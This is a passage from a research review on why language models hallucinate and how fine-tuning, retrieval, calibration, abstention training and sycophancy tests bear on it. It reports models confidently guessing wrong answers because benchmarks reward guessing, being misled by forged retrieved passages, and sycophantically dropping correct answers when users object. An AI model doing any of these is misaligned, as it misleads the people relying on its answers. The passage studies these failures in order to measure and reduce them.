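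Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied how fine-tuning can make a model lose facts it already had. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones.

To find out why, they taught the model which countries a set of invented places belong to. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In both cases the model was learning to state things it had no basis for. But after a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real facts by 39 points, while the random labels lowered it by no more than 4. With 10,000 facts, partly random names lowered accuracy by an intermediate amount.

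Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference between similar names. As with ROME's edits, a change made for one name also affects similar names. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece shifts its answer about Milan slightly towards Greece, and thousands of these shifts add up.

Their repair, self-distillation, first trains the model for one pass on known facts and keeps a frozen copy. While the model learns the new facts, a penalty keeps its probabilities close to the copy's. This cut the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. A developer who only wants to teach a format can train the attention weights and keep the MLPs fixed. A model trained this way learned 1% of the new facts and kept its accuracy on the old ones at 93%.

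The random labels are weaker evidence against learned guessing than they seem, because a model might learn to guess only about things that look like random labels. The test questions also covered only facts the model knew well, so they couldn't show whether it had begun to guess about unfamiliar ones. Interference probably explains most of the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues measured, while learned guessing is a better explanation for Becker and colleagues' biographies.

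A model that forgets a fact in this way may still have it stored. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on invented biographies and found that learning unknown facts made them pay less attention to the person's name in the question. The harm spread mainly through shared wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions that had similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on questions that had the same meaning but different wording.

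They then trained a model on unknown facts first and known facts last, with the known facts making up 20% of the data. On questions about real-world facts, it did slightly better than a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same known facts in from the start helped less. The known facts used at the end didn't include the answers to the test questions, so those answers must have still been in the weights. By the definitions used here, much of this forgetting is a failure of inference behaviour, even though new content triggered it.

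### Repeating a new fact and reasoning with it

Even when fine-tuning succeeds, the model may only be able to repeat the new fact. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) call this the Knowing-Using Gap in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They trained six models, with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, on facts from a biomedical and an academic database, written as questions and answers. Before training, the models could recall only about 4–6% of these facts.

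In one example, the models learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. They were then asked which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo. After training, the models correctly answered 97–100% of questions about a single fact but only 5–18% of those that required chaining two facts. They correctly answered 77–98% when they only had to find what two facts had in common, such as the protein that carries both of two drugs. In that case, the answer was usually one they had already learned to give.

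To look for the cause, the researchers used a method related to causal tracing that they call self-patching. While the model processed a chained question, they copied its activations at the name from one layer into another, then let it continue. This added no information from outside the model. The table shows the percentage of chained biomedical questions that three Qwen 2.5 models answered correctly.

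| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 7.8 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Reasoning step by step | 13.2 | 28.8 | 39.0 |
| Activations copied from an unrelated fact | 15.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 |
| The model's own activations, moved to the best layer | 44.0 | 54.2 | 50.4 |

Activations helped most when the researchers took them from early or late layers and moved them into the middle ones. Dai and colleagues infer that fine-tuning stores a new fact where the model can recite it, but not where the middle layers can combine it with another fact. Once the model recites the fact correctly, the training loss is close to zero, so further training does little to change where the fact is stored.

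Moving activations gives an upper limit but isn't a usable method, because choosing the best layers requires knowing the right answers. The researchers also built the idea into training by adding a penalty that pulls the middle layer's activations at the name towards those of a later layer. This nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in two Qwen models and raised it by about 20% (in relative terms) in two Llama models, without harming recitation. The modest gain in Llama suggests that a misplaced fact is only part of the problem there.

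The training format may also be part of the explanation, since the models learned each fact as a bare question and answer. Slocum and colleagues had more success implanting facts with many varied documents. Ordinary text isn't enough by itself, though. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) reports that the best models trained further on text about updated facts scored below 2% on questions that required reasoning with those facts.

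### How retrieval works

Retrieval avoids this problem by placing the fact in the prompt, where the model can use its ordinary reading ability. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, describe a typical system (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation):

1. Search: in advance, the software cuts the documents into overlapping chunks of 1,000 tokens, and a small model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question and finds the 20 chunks whose lists are most similar.
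2. Selection: a second model reads the question together with each of the 20 chunks and keeps the four most relevant.
3. Insertion: the software puts these four chunks above the question, with an instruction to answer only from them.
4. Answer: the language model processes the whole prompt and answers as usual.

Yang and colleagues compared this system with two kinds of fine-tuning, using questions about events in 2024, after the models' pretraining data ended. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

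| Model | No help (%) | Trained on the articles (%) | Retrieval (%) | Trained on questions about the articles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Training on questions outperformed retrieval, but the comparison gave it an advantage. The researchers trained models on questions that one language model had written about a set of passages, then tested them on questions that another had written about the same passages. The trained models could therefore learn the format and some of the tested facts from the training questions, while the models with retrieval saw only three examples of the format.

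The researchers also restricted fine-tuning to part of the attention weights. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, training only attention taught a model almost no new facts. If that holds here, the study underestimates the value of training on the articles, and much of the success of training on questions came from learning how such questions work. The school science results also support this explanation, because training on questions helped about as much there, even though far fewer of the facts can have been new to the models.

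The advantage of retrieval over no help at all is more secure. It more than doubled every model's score without changing a single weight.

### Where retrieval goes wrong

A retrieval system can fail before the model generates any text, because the search doesn't find what the question needs. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call the retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. By this standard, the text was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions they took from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions each combine two to four facts. Such questions are hard for a search program because the second fact may share no words with the question. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) also reports that searching by matching words can discard facts these questions need. These failures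 come from missing content, and a better search can fix them.

A model sometimes answers from its parametric knowledge even when the right text is in the prompt. This seems to be uncommon when the prompt contains one clear passage. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), when a passage contradicted the models' training and nothing else in the prompt referred to the answer they had learned, four of the five models followed the passage 94–100% of the time.

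*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes models as relying on memory for well-known facts and on the prompt when they are less confident. But *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's popularity is a weaker predictor of whether a model follows the prompt than whether the fact changes over time or people dispute it. Models were least likely to follow the prompt on changing or disputed facts. This is a problem for retrieval, since developers often use it because a fact has changed, such as the name of a company's chief executive.

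A model that nearly always follows the prompt will also follow a false passage. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this by replacing the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and placing the passage among four others that didn't contain the answer. Small models were told to abstain if the text was misleading, but the instruction failed. It is hard for a small model to follow because nothing in the prompt contradicts the false passage, and a model that lacks the fact has nothing to check it against.

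Training a model to trust retrieved documents more would help it accept correct updates, such as a new chief executive's name, but would also make it easier to mislead with a forged page. Checking the documents before they reach the model avoids this trade-off.

Retrieved text can cause errors even when it is true. The conflict study cites a 2024 experiment by Cheng and colleagues that used questions six models could answer unaided. When the researchers added a passage to the prompt, the models dropped the answer they had learned in more than 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. A system that always retrieves something can therefore get questions wrong that the model would have answered correctly alone.

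The last failure is answering when the retrieved text is insufficient. Joren and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well when the text was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The best models still answered correctly in 35–62% of the insufficient cases, partly by combining the text with what they had stored, so a rule that made them abstain in all such cases would lose those correct answers.

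Newer models still differ widely in this respect. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested 14 models on questions the models had no good basis for answering, including some that asked for a value missing from the supplied document. Nearly all the models were very good at finding information in a document, but their overall scores for restraint and well-judged confidence ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 out of 1. Being good at finding information evidently doesn't make a model admit when it is missing.

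### Wrong answers with the right document

The hardest failure to explain is a wrong answer when the right document is in the prompt, which is common in small models. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested models by giving them the passage that contained the answer. On facts it didn't already know, a 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer only 14.6% of the time, or about 21% with more lenient marking. In 61% of this model's failures, its reply had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and in another 24% it hedged or declined to answer.

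Larger models make subtler mistakes. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tests models on unusual medical cases, with the relevant case report supplied. The strongest general-purpose models most often erred by doing a different task from the one asked, even when they seemed to have understood the report. Other errors came from leaving out a condition that the answer depended on. In MedGemma, a medical model from Google, 35.3% of the main errors came from failing to extract or use the answer in the report.

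These failures count as inference behaviour under the supply test. The content is in the prompt, so its absence can't be the cause, and storing the same fact in the weights would not teach the model to answer the question it was asked. The test is valid only if the text is sufficient in Joren and colleagues' sense. A case report might assume medical knowledge that the model lacks, in which case missing content would be part of the cause.

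Another possible cause is a stored fact that competes with the document, and invented people can help to rule it out. Suppose a model answers "Edgeworthstown" even when the prompt gives Maria Edgeworth's true birthplace, but answers correctly when a sentence of the same form gives the birthplace of the invented Brigid Kilvarra. The model can use a document, so its stored fact about Edgeworth must be overriding the prompt. The developer could correct that fact or train the model to give documents more weight. If the model gets Kilvarra's birthplace wrong too, the cause can't be a stored birthplace, so the fault is in how the model reads the document.

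## Calibration and the choice between answering and abstaining

A model that lacks a fact, or can't recall it, hallucinates only if it answers instead of abstaining (declining because it is unsure). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Three different dates are a strong sign that the model should have abstained, so the error came from answering when unsure as well as from the missing birthday.

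### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways, such as the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens, the share of repeated answers that agree, or a percentage it states when asked.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compute

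ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in a bin and n is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 true-or-false questions, and two bins are enough.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Low confidence | 40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in the first bin and slightly underconfident in the second.

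A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful for deciding when to abstain. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't help anyone pick out the wrong answers. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The earlier two-bin example scores only about 0.56 because wrong answers are nearly as common in one bin as in the other.

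### Why pretraining leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model would learn to hallucinate even from training text without a single error. Their argument starts from the premise that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Take a test made up half of true statements and half of random false ones. Anyone can use a language model to sort them by accepting each statement whose probability under the model is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is about 0.27%. Kalai and colleagues prove that

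error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration.

The factor of two comes from the way the test is built. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the sorter accepts it, the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much. If the sorter instead errs by rejecting true statements, much of the real text lies below the cut-off, and a calibrated model puts about as much probability there too. Because there are few true statements and each one below the cut-off gets at most 1/|E|, nearly all of that probability must fall on false ones.

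The next premise is that pretraining keeps δ small, where δ is the difference between how often real text lies above the cut-off and how often the model's own output does. If the model produced text above the cut-off too often, scaling down the probabilities of that text would lower the training penalty, so training should already have made this simple correction.

The remaining premise about pretraining is that some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other people's. To estimate how many such facts are missing from the training data, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a net belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training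 data, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The full bound subtracts several terms:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, and N is the number of examples. With s at 20% and perfect calibration, the bound is about 8% for a million birthdays and 18% for a hundred million. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

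Facts seen once are only a proxy for facts never seen. A model may well memorise a birthday from a single obituary, and the bound doesn't imply that the model will get that birthday wrong.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues think that developers' tests discourage this. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. When abstaining earns no credit, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average.

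The follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

The remedy they propose is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a chosen threshold. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

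p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore better than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if p = 0.6 | Expected score if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

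In the first row, wrong answers cost nothing, so guessing always pays. (The 2025 paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint.)

Kalai and colleagues then tried this on four of the strongest models of late 2025, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised every model's score.

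Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard. When the researchers deducted a point for each error but didn't tell the models, GPT-5 scored 0.05 and Grok 4 scored 0.02. Telling them raised the scores to 0.18 and 0.22. The models had the same weights in both cases, so many of the errors came from a readiness to guess, which one sentence in the prompt could reduce. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, the models still guessed too often. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero and would have done better to abstain on every question.

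### What the argument doesn't cover

The bound applies to models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that hallucination is inevitable for every possible model. Its proof numbers all models and all questions, then defines the correct answer to each question to be different from the output of the model with the same number. Every model therefore fails at least once. However, the proof counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", so it shows that no model can answer every question correctly, not that every model must state falsehoods.

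The bound implies that a model that never errs must be badly calibrated as measured by δ, which compares the model's output with real text. For example, a model that answers every question about a stranger's birthday with "I don't know" uses those words far more often than real text does, but the confidence it reports to users could still be perfectly calibrated.

Many hallucinations don't involve a fact that was missing from the training data. Books and articles usually appear on several web pages, so few are one-off facts, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to models that represent such facts poorly. The bound also explains little about the facts that large models encode but fail to recall. When DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", no fact was missing. The model processes tokens rather than letters, and a reasoning model from the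 same company got the right answer by spelling the word out.

The theorem also assumes that facts are random and independent. Real facts can often be partly guessed, such as the birthplace of someone with an Irish surname, and this would lower the error rate. Errors in the training text would raise it.

The claim about grading is the least tested part of the argument, because nobody has changed how the main leaderboards grade answers and measured the effect on new models. The closest evidence comes from training experiments. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier experiments that trained three models with two different rewards. One gave nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, and the other penalised wrong answers. When the test penalised errors, models trained with the second reward scored better in all six comparisons.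 This is expected, since they were trained under that rule, but it shows that the reward can change how readily a model guesses. Whether leaderboards have the same effect on commercial models depends on how closely developers follow them.

### Confidence before and after post-training

Early results suggested that models are well calibrated until post-training. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had models judge their own proposed answers and used the probability of the word "True" as a measure of confidence. According to a review by Şenol and colleagues, this confidence matched accuracy moderately well. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning.

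Newer work extends this to answers in the model's own words. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights on four datasets. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated.

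Their explanation resembles the argument about δ. If a model is 70% confident in a set of answers but right only 60% of the time, making those answers less probable would lower the pretraining penalty. The model can learn this correction only if it can predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. That is easy for a short answer but much harder when the answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't yet written. Post-training removes this penalty because it rewards something other than matching real text.

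The chat format may add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that chat models often begin with words such as "Certainly", so the probability of the first token is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. The model has the same stored facts in both cases, so the extra confidence must come from inference behaviour.

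Temperature scaling easily repairs some of the damage to calibration. It fits a single temperature to a set of questions with known answers. In the two-bin example, a temperature of 2 turns a confidence of 0.90 into 0.75, which matches the accuracy in that bin. It also turns 0.60 into about 0.55, which is further from that bin's accuracy of 0.65. The ECE falls from 0.11 to 0.04. The model's most probable answers don't change, and the AUROC in this example stays at 0.56. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses this method as a baseline for repairing four preference-tuned models, chosen because they were badly calibrated.

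Further training can also restore calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained it in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning brought the average ECE down to 0.034, with an AUROC of 0.879. More reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by making the model more accurate. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so the improvement in calibration might not carry over to other subjects.

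Some recent commercial models are still badly calibrated on questions they can't answer. In their August 2026 tests, Şenol and colleagues also asked the 14 models to state their confidence in each answer. On answers given without hedging, the ECE ranged from 0.14 for Claude 5 Sonnet to 0.74 for Gemma 4 31B. These figures are far higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because a quarter of the questions concerned invented people, places and works, and every confident answer to those was wrong. The models' overall scores on the invented items ranged from 0.11 to 0.93 out of 1. By the carry-over test, their general tendency to make things up therefore ranges from very slight to strong.

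Good calibration and restraint don't reliably go together. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged on 86% of the questions, more than any other model, but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42 when it answered. GPT-5.4-mini abstained or hedged on only 28%, yet its ECE of 0.37 was the second lowest. A developer who improves one therefore can't assume that the other has improved.

### How a model settles on an answer

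A model may hold information about whether a question is answerable and still fail to act on it. Nguyen and colleagues looked for such information in ten tuned models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Their three benchmarks included questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that didn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with one needed document removed.

Before the model writes anything, it has a logit for every possible first token. The researchers took the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know". A positive margin predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the margin matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

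The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81, so a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about four times in five. Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

The parts of the network that promote answering mostly act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Strengthening either group reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Amplifying the parts that promote answering by up to three times cut abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 21%, but raised answers to unanswerable ones from about 30% to 42%. Amplifying the parts that promote abstaining had roughly the opposite effect.

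Nguyen and colleagues did better by training a small separate network to decide whether to answer or abstain based on the contributions of these parts. Its decisions were correct 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin, a gain of 12.2 points. Wrongful abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. A network of the same size that used other, randomly chosen parts of the model scored about 69%, so the gain didn't come just from adding a trained network. On two datasets that the small network hadn't been trained on, the gain was 6.9 points.

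The small network added no facts about the questions, so the improvement must come from better use of information the model already had. Nguyen and colleagues call the original failure to use this information well a failure of control rather than knowledge. Under the definitions used here, it is a failure of inference behaviour.

The result covers only questions that nobody could answer from the information given. The question about Maria Edgeworth's birthplace differs because it has an answer, which the model gets wrong. The signals for the two cases may differ, since a question about the distant future often looks unanswerable from its wording alone, but the wording of a question about a novelist does not show whether a particular model knows the answer. The smaller gain on new datasets suggests that the network had partly learned features of the benchmarks it trained on.

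### Training models to abstain

One way to train for abstention is to reward accurate statements of confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) compares several such rewards, all of which penalise the squared difference between the stated confidence and a target. In the simplest version, the target is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p and the model states q, the expected penalty is

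p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected Brier penalty is smallest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being right, p. If that probability is 70%, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while claiming certainty gives 0.30. Developers usually add a reward for correct answers, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by giving obviously wrong answers with a stated confidence of zero.

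The other way is to penalise wrong answers directly. Terven and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B. A right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one scored −t, and "I don't know" scored 0. This is the threshold rule from above on a different scale. They compared reinforcement learning with a separate *selector*, a copy of the model trained on 8,000 answers to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. With the selector, an answer is shown only if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

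They tested these methods on new questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The table gives percentages of all questions, averaged over the two thresholds and calculated from the reported coverage and error rates. The model abstained on nearly all the remaining questions.

| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: wrong |
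|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45 | 34 | 15 | 42 |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 22 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Original model's confidence, calibrated | 16 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Learned selector | 26 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

On TriviaQA, the selector removed nearly nine in ten of the wrong answers, but also about four in ten of the right ones. Gekhman and colleagues saw a smaller loss of right answers when they trained a model to say "I don't know" about unknown facts. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the use. A wrong drug dose can kill, whereas a wrong answer in a pub quiz carries no penalty, so a model for quizzes should guess.

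The four versions of reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results across training runs, possibly because this kind of training only compares responses to the same question with one another. If none of those responses is an abstention, the penalty t lowers every score by the same amount and cancels out. A model that never abstains therefore gets no signal that abstaining would have been better. Supervised training on example abstentions beforehand might help.

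The selector transferred poorly to Natural Questions. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but it had been calibrated on TriviaQA and overestimated the chance of being right on the harder questions. Its average score was slightly below zero. Automatic grading may explain part of the low score, because it rejected some answers that a human reviewer accepted, but even after partial corrections the selector did no better than a program that always answers "I don't know".

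## Sycophancy as giving way against what the model can answer

Sycophancy can make a model take back a correct answer, unlike abstaining, which withholds an answer that may be wrong. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans. The model correctly answers "humans". The user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model apologises and switches to the Stegosaurus. The user gave no information about dinosaurs that would justify the change.

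### Factual, opinion and social sycophancy

Researchers use the word for at least three behaviours, each with its own tests. The three benchmarks in the table come up again below.

| Kind | What the model does | A common test |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Gives up a right answer, or accepts a false claim, because the user disagrees | SycEval: ask a mathematical or medical question, object to the answer, and count right answers that turn wrong |
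| Opinion | Takes the side that fits the user's stated views | Perez: the user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions |
| Social | Protects the user's self-image at the expense of candour | ELEPHANT: ask for advice, and count replies that validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise |

Only tests of factual sycophancy have a right answer to compare the model's answer with. On the Perez questions, a model that sided with users as often as against them would score 50%. Part of ELEPHANT's test makes up for the lack of a right answer by describing the same quarrel twice, once from each side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is probably telling them what they want to hear.

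A model should change its answer when a user gives good evidence against it. If it says Maria Edgeworth was born in Edgeworthstown and the user quotes a parish register from Black Bourton, it should accept the correction. SycEval therefore counts changes from right to wrong (regressive) separately from changes from wrong to right (progressive). It also uses four increasingly strong objections, from plain disagreement to one with a citation. Giving way to a false citation is more excusable than giving way to "are you sure?".

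Even a bare objection carries some evidence, because people presumably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose a model's answer has a chance *p* of being right, and users object to a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is right is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

With *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.6, an answer that was 90% likely to be right is still 75% likely, so the model should keep it. An answer that was 60% likely falls to 33%. The model would then be justified in calling the answer doubtful, but not in apologizing and stating a different answer as fact.

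### The flip rate and what it shows

The usual measure of factual sycophancy is the flip rate:

flip rate = (right first answers that turn wrong after an objection) / (all right first answers)

Genadi and colleagues put questions from TruthfulQA, the set about popular misconceptions, to Gemma 3 4B and objected to every answer.

| First answer | Second answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 31% |
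| Right | Wrong | 21% |
| Wrong | Right | 11% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 36% |

The model first answered about 52% of the questions correctly, then gave up its correct answer on 21% of all questions, so it flipped on about 40% of the questions it had first got right. Dividing by all questions instead would make a model that is usually wrong look firm, because it has few correct answers to give up.

The clearest sign of a failure in inference behaviour is a model dropping a right answer when the user objects. The model has just recalled the fact, its weights haven't changed, and the question is still in the prompt, so a missing fact can't explain the second answer. A tester can get stronger evidence by using an invented person. For example, the prompt states that the novelist Brigid Kilvarra was born in Ennis, the model repeats this when asked, and the tester then objects. If the model now names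 another town, the change can't come from a stored birthplace, because Kilvarra doesn't exist.

Sycophancy is hard to separate from poor calibration when the model's first answer was only slightly more probable than another. Greedy decoding picks an answer with a probability of 0.35 over one with 0.33, and the model appears to know the answer. If it switches after the user objects, the change reflects both poor calibration, since the model stated a near guess as fact, and deference to the user. Genadi and colleagues took one greedy answer per question, so some of their flips are probably of this kind.

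Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tried to exclude such cases by keeping only questions a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The questions were simple, such as 18 − 12, and the user suggested an answer in advance. With this filter, Qwen3-30B hardly ever agreed with a false suggestion. On unfiltered TruthfulQA questions, 49.8% of its outputs agreed with the user's misinformation. The two sets differ in much more than the filter, but the contrast suggests that models give way mostly where their own answer is uncertain.

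Two additions to the test would help separate the causes. The tester can first ask each question several times and keep only those the model always gets right. The tester can also run a version in which the user asks for the answer again without objecting. If asking again changes 10% of the right answers and objecting changes 40%, the objection accounts for about 30 percentage points.

### How steering works

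Steering changes a tendency without touching the weights, which makes it a useful test of whether sycophancy is separate from knowledge. Yang and colleagues, in their study of where sycophancy comes from, built a steering direction as follows:

1. They took 450 prompts in which a user describes their life and opinions and then asks a question with options A and B. They made two copies of each, one ending with the letter that agrees with the user and one with the other letter. The agreeing letter was A exactly half the time, so that the direction would not simply encode "A".
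2. They ran the model on both copies, recorded the residual stream at the final letter in a given layer, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Everything the two copies share cancels out.
3. They averaged these differences over all the prompts and scaled the result to length one. This gives the direction v̂.
4. While the model processed new prompts, they added a multiple of the direction at every token position in that layer:

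h′ = h + ασv̂

Here h is the original activation, σ is how much activations usually vary along the direction, and α is the chosen strength. A positive α should make the model more sycophantic and a negative α less so. The researchers tried every layer at several strengths and chose the layer with the largest effect, excluding settings that stopped the model from giving a valid answer.

They then steered three open models on 20 prompts that expressed plausible but misguided beliefs, and another model scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. With α at 3, the average score rose from 23 to 50 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but hardly changed in OLMo 3. With α at −3, all three models scored 16 or 17, down from between 22 and 27. Only OLMo's drop of 11 points was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. The replies stayed coherent. In this small test, adding sycophancy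 was easier than removing it, partly because the scores were already low before steering.

### Steering a model to keep its answer

Genadi and colleagues instead trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the model is giving way, and used the probe's weights as the direction. They did this for the residual stream, the MLPs and each attention head, and compared the results with two simpler changes. The table shows flip rates on TruthfulQA.

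| Change | Gemma 3 4B (%) | Llama 3.2 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Probe direction in the MLPs | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |

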